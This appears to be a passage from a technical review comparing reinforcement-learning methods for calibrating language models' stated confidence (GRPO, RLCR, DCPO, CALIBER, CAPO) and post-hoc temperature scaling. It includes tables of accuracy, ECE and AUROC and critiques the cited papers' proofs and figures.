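Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, on mathematics problems for 120 steps. Under GRPO, as average confidence on AIME 2024 rose above 0.98, the variance of the scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their results table shows positive calibration error, which counts only overconfident bins, rising from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME 2024. Their text instead gives a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 for that test, but the table lists those figures as averages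 over five mathematics tests.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Positive calibration error is only part of the sum that makes up ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, yet after GRPO it is larger on all five tests. Ma and colleagues may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. An average confidence of 0.98 with 42.5% accuracy would also imply an ECE of at least 0.555, but the table gives 0.370, so the average confidence and the ECE can't come from the same scores. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, and it is supported by AUROC, which fell on average over the five tests from 0.796 to 0.749 for the token-based score and from 0.609 to 0.532 for written confidence.

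The next table compares GRPO with RLCR and with the method that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO).

| Training and confidence score | Accuracy, five tests, % | ECE, five tests | MATH-500, % | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, written | 46.4 | 0.435 | 82.8 | 25.8 |
| GRPO, token-based | 60.4 | 0.248 | 90.4 | 42.5 |
| GRPO, written | 57.4 | 0.372 | 88.0 | 40.0 |
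| RLCR, written | 56.5 | 0.139 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| DCPO, written | 60.8 | 0.128 | 90.2 | 41.6 |

The widely quoted fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 compares DCPO with the model before any reinforcement learning. GRPO alone lowered ECE to 0.372 by raising accuracy, and RLCR's ECE was within about 0.01 of DCPO's. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly in accuracy, and its size depends on the prompt, because asking the GRPO model to write a confidence score lowered its accuracy by three points. Under that prompt, RLCR was only 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO on average, but it was 7.2 points less accurate on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

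### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between two gradients. Let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence of a response $y$, $\bar c$ the policy's average confidence and $a$ its accuracy. The calibration objective is to reduce a loss $\ell(\bar c,a)$. If the policy is overconfident, reducing the loss means lowering $\bar c$, which the policy can do by moving probability from high-confidence responses to low-confidence ones. This shift also lowers accuracy if high-confidence responses are right more often.

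Formally, they measure the alignment of the two gradients with an inner product based on the Fisher information, as in the natural gradient. With $J_{\text{cal}}=-\ell(\bar c,a)$, they obtain

$$\langle\nabla a,\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\bar c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\phi)$$

This is negative if the policy is overconfident and if confidence and correctness are positively correlated, which are the two stated assumptions.

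The proof also implicitly assumes that the accuracy $a$ in the loss is fixed, although it changes as the policy changes. Suppose, for example, that half of a policy's responses have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.85 and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 50%. Moving all the probability to the second half lowers average confidence to 0.85, as the argument requires, but accuracy falls to 40%, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.45.

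With a squared-error loss and the missing derivative included, the inner product becomes

$$2(\bar c-a)\,a(1-a)\,(1-d)$$

where $d$ is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since $d$ is below 1 except in the case of perfect separation, the result is positive for every overconfident policy that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The two gradients then agree, because a policy that becomes more accurate also narrows the gap.

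The conflict is real for an algorithm that measures accuracy once per batch and then uses it as a fixed target, but RLCR does not do this. Its squared-error term gives a right answer $2q-1$ more than a wrong one at the same confidence $q$, so the term rewards accuracy when $q$ is above one half and penalises it when $q$ is below. For an overconfident model, the conflict would therefore arise only later in training, on hard problems where the model has learned to state low confidence.

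That prediction fits much of the data. RLCR matched GRPO on MATH-500 but lost accuracy on AIME. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved only about a third of the MATH problems even after GRPO, RLCR lost 7.5 points on MATH. But the incentive can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B also lost 2.4 points on MATH, where its confidence was presumably high, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the factor of $2q$ in any group whose responses all state the same confidence.

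### Separate rewards for separate tokens

DCPO separates the correctness reward from the confidence reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence score. Advantages are computed only from correctness for tokens before the marker, and only from the confidence reward for tokens after it. The reasoning and answer are therefore no longer rewarded for being predictably wrong, although both kinds of update still change the same parameters.

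The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the response's own correctness and the accuracy of its group. If two of eight responses are right, group accuracy is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. Group accuracy estimates the policy's chance of solving the problem with less noise than a single 0 or 1 does. The response's own correctness is needed to teach the model to distinguish its good solutions from its bad ones.

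The theorem that Ma and colleagues prove about DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, but Tan and colleagues point out that the absolute distance is not one. The average absolute distance is smallest at the median of the targets, not the mean. If a model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, its best score is therefore the median target, which is 0.15 when it solves a problem 30% of the time and 0.85 when it solves it 70% of the time. The reward thus encourages scores that are too low in the first case and too high in the second. With the squared distance, the best scores would be 0.3 and 0.7.

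Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn:

| Variant | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| Target from group accuracy only | 60.5 | 0.209 |
| Target from own correctness only | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| Both rewards applied to all tokens | 57.3 | 0.258 |

Applying both rewards to all tokens lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE to 0.258. Shared gradients alone can't explain this ECE, since RLCR also applies one reward to all tokens and reached 0.139, so the form of the confidence reward must matter too. On three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy (51.5% and 51.4%), while RLCR reached 48.2%. ECE was 0.175 for DCPO, 0.186 for RLCR and 0.287 for GRPO.

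Accuracy and calibration do not seem to conflict inherently. Under RLCR, a model that reports its confidence honestly gets the most reward by being as accurate as it can, and a single summed reward often lowers accuracy only slightly. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and found RLCR's accuracy within a percentage point of RLVR's for both (78.6% against 78.9%, and 82.6% against 83.3%). On the science questions of GPQA, however, the larger model scored 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with RLVR. Neither version had been trained on such questions, so a summed reward can substantially lower accuracy on other tasks even when it barely affects accuracy on the training task.

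### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* is also the name of a training method in which the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves problems like the given one, so the target is the accuracy of its group of responses to that prompt. After answering, it can also consider its solution, so the target is whether that solution is correct. The method adds a squared-error reward for each score to the correctness reward. If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the first score should be near 0.63 in every attempt, while the second should be higher after a correct solution than after an incorrect one.

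Finlay and colleagues compared several positions and targets, using simplified versions of earlier methods. For CALIBER, the table shows the score stated after answering.

| Position of the score and its target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence reward (RLVR) | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| After, own correctness (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
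| After, group accuracy | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After, halfway target as in DCPO | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before, group accuracy | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the larger model, a confidence score stated only before reasoning had an excellent ECE but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, because it was nearly constant at the model's average accuracy. CALIBER was clearly best for the smaller model and roughly level with three other methods for the larger one. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on this same test set, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

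The new tasks allow a fairer comparison, and CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA for both models. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on the new tasks in all six combinations of model and test, although the swapped version did slightly better on mathematics for the smaller model. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was about 5%, CALIBER's ECE was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one. Its accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 and 1.6 points below RLVR's for the two models.

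### Skewed starting scores

CALIBER needed a warm-up phase that rewarded only the first confidence score. When Finlay and colleagues trained with all the rewards from the start, the first score collapsed to a few values and never recovered. All responses to a prompt have the same group-accuracy target. If they also state nearly the same confidence, their rewards for that confidence hardly differ, and the correctness reward dominates the advantages.

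Any reward based on written confidence scores can meet a similar obstacle, because training can only reinforce scores that the model sometimes writes. If a model writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses, a group of eight responses will include a different score only about 8% of the time. Models often cluster their scores like this before training, as Fan, Gao and colleagues found.

One way around the problem is to compute the score instead of sampling it, for example with the probability-weighted digit average $\bar q$ from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*. This average is differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so a developer could minimise $(\bar q-r)^2$ directly. Every response would then contribute to the gradient, even if the model always wrote the same digit. The average can also fall between digits, so a model could express 0.63 with 0.6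 and 0.7 as its only likely outputs. But this method does not remove the skew entirely, because the gradient on a digit's logit in the softmax model is still proportional to that digit's probability. A digit with probability 0.001 therefore gains slowly.

A readout can help even without such training, since Fan, Gao and colleagues' digit averages had a higher AUROC. For tasks with fixed labels, Yaldiz and colleagues' separate cross-entropy loss works on the same principle, because it acts on the label's probability rather than on a sampled number.

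### Training the ranking of responses

Selecting among a model's own attempts requires right responses to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores don't have to be probabilities. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train this ranking directly with a method called CAPO. They score each response by its average log-probability per token. Their AUC compares only responses to the same question, whereas the AUROC figures above pool responses to different questions.

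The GRPO gradient can be written as a sum over pairs of one right and one wrong response. For a pair in which the right response scores higher by $t$, GRPO in effect minimises the loss $-t$. This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a very wide gap in one pair can offset a wrong order in another. For example, gaps of 3 and −1 give an average loss of −1, which is lower than the −0.5 from two gaps of 0.5, even though they rank only one of the two pairs correctly and so give an AUC of 0.5 instead of 1.

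CAPO replaces this with the logistic loss

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant of about 0.5. The loss is 1.06 on average for gaps of 3 and −1 and 0.31 for two gaps of 0.5, so it prefers the correctly ordered pairs. The advantage of each response then depends on how it ranks. A right response with low probability gets a large positive advantage, and one that already scores far above all the wrong ones gets almost none.

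On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUC of 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO. The 1.5B model had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.63. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. When an algorithm used the scores to choose among several responses to each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, CAPO was five percentage points more accurate than GRPO for both models, a difference of three problems.

Wang and colleagues prove that minimising GRPO's loss does not guarantee a good AUC. This is weaker than what they say they prove, which is that reward-only advantages cause the decline in AUC they observe under GRPO. CAPO also ignores wrong responses that are very probable under the starting model and right responses that are very improbable under it, on the grounds that the latter are probably lucky guesses. Without this filter, accuracy stagnated or fell. But the filter could reduce coverage over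 many attempts, because it ignores the kind of rare right responses that He and colleagues tried to reinforce in theorem proving. Wang and colleagues measured neither pass@k at large $k$ nor ECE.

### Several answers with probabilities

A model that states one answer with a confidence of 0.5 gives no information about the alternatives. If it lists $K$ different answers with a probability for each, one can score every answer with the RLCR reward and add the results. The expected total is

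$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(p_i^2-(q_i-p_i)^2\right)$$

The best policy is to list the $K$ most probable answers with their true probabilities. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model receives a reward of 0.38 for listing all three and 0.25 for listing only the first. The reward therefore favors keeping alternatives that an ordinary correctness reward would train the model to drop. The grader must check that the answers differ, because listing the best one three times would receive 0.75. According to Tan and colleagues, Shuford and colleagues studied a related rule in 1966, with a fixed bonus for listing the right answer.

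Single-answer training enforces this kind of consistency only indirectly. The RLCR researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence of each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, though RLCR came closer to the ideal than RLVR. A model that writes all its answers in one response can at least consider them together when it assigns probabilities.

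### Temperature scaling

Rescaling does not change the model or its answers. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, divides the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the confidence. For a fixed list of answers, this gives

$$\hat c_T(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling fits $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on answers already marked right or wrong. It is tempering with a power of $1/T$, so it exactly reverses tempering with a power of $T$. If training has tempered with a power of 4, raising a calibrated probability of 0.70 to 0.967, a temperature of 4 restores the 0.70.

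Kadavath and colleagues tested temperature rescaling in 2022 on a model trained with RLHF. The probabilities it gave to answer options looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them. With two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86. The result suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly, without destroying the information in them. However, the test used multiple-choice answers from an older model, and training with a reward of 0 or 1 for verdicts can make probabilities jump much more abruptly between near 0 and near 1.

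One temperature can't suit every case if training has sharpened some answers more than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Johnathan Xie and colleagues instead trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features. Because different answers get different temperatures, the method can improve or worsen their ranking.

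A classifier trained on the model's finished responses is still more flexible. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a complete language model as the classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics. Ma and colleagues concluded that correction after training is insufficient because the classifier they tested had an AUROC of only 0.575. But theirs was a three-layer network whose only input was the log-probabilities of likely tokens, so its low score is weak evidence about stronger classifiers.

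### When rescaling fails

Saturated scores, such as those of the original model in Xie and colleagues' trivia experiment, are the first obstacle. Dividing log-odds by a temperature can spread the scores out if the software has kept enough precision, but a score stored as exactly 1 stays at 1 at every temperature.

With two options, temperature scaling also can't move a score across one half. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 on a group of answers, only 40% of which are right. Raising the temperature moves the score toward 0.5 but never below it. Dividing the log-odds by the temperature and also adding a constant solves this, but the constant has to be fitted too.

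A temperature fitted on one task may be wrong for another. If a model choosing between two options is always 95% confident but right 70% of the time, the best temperature is about 3.5, which lowers its confidence to 70%. On an easier task where the model is still 95% confident but right 90% of the time, the same temperature makes its confidence 20 percentage points too low, when it was 5 points too high before rescaling. More flexible corrections have the same weakness. The classifier trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.33 on new tasks.

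Rescaling also can't restore a score's lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, written confidence after GRPO had an average AUROC of 0.532, so a rule that maps each score to its measured accuracy would give right and wrong answers nearly the same value. The same model's token-based score had an AUROC of 0.749. For that model, switching to the token-based score would help a user find errors more than any rescaling of the written one.
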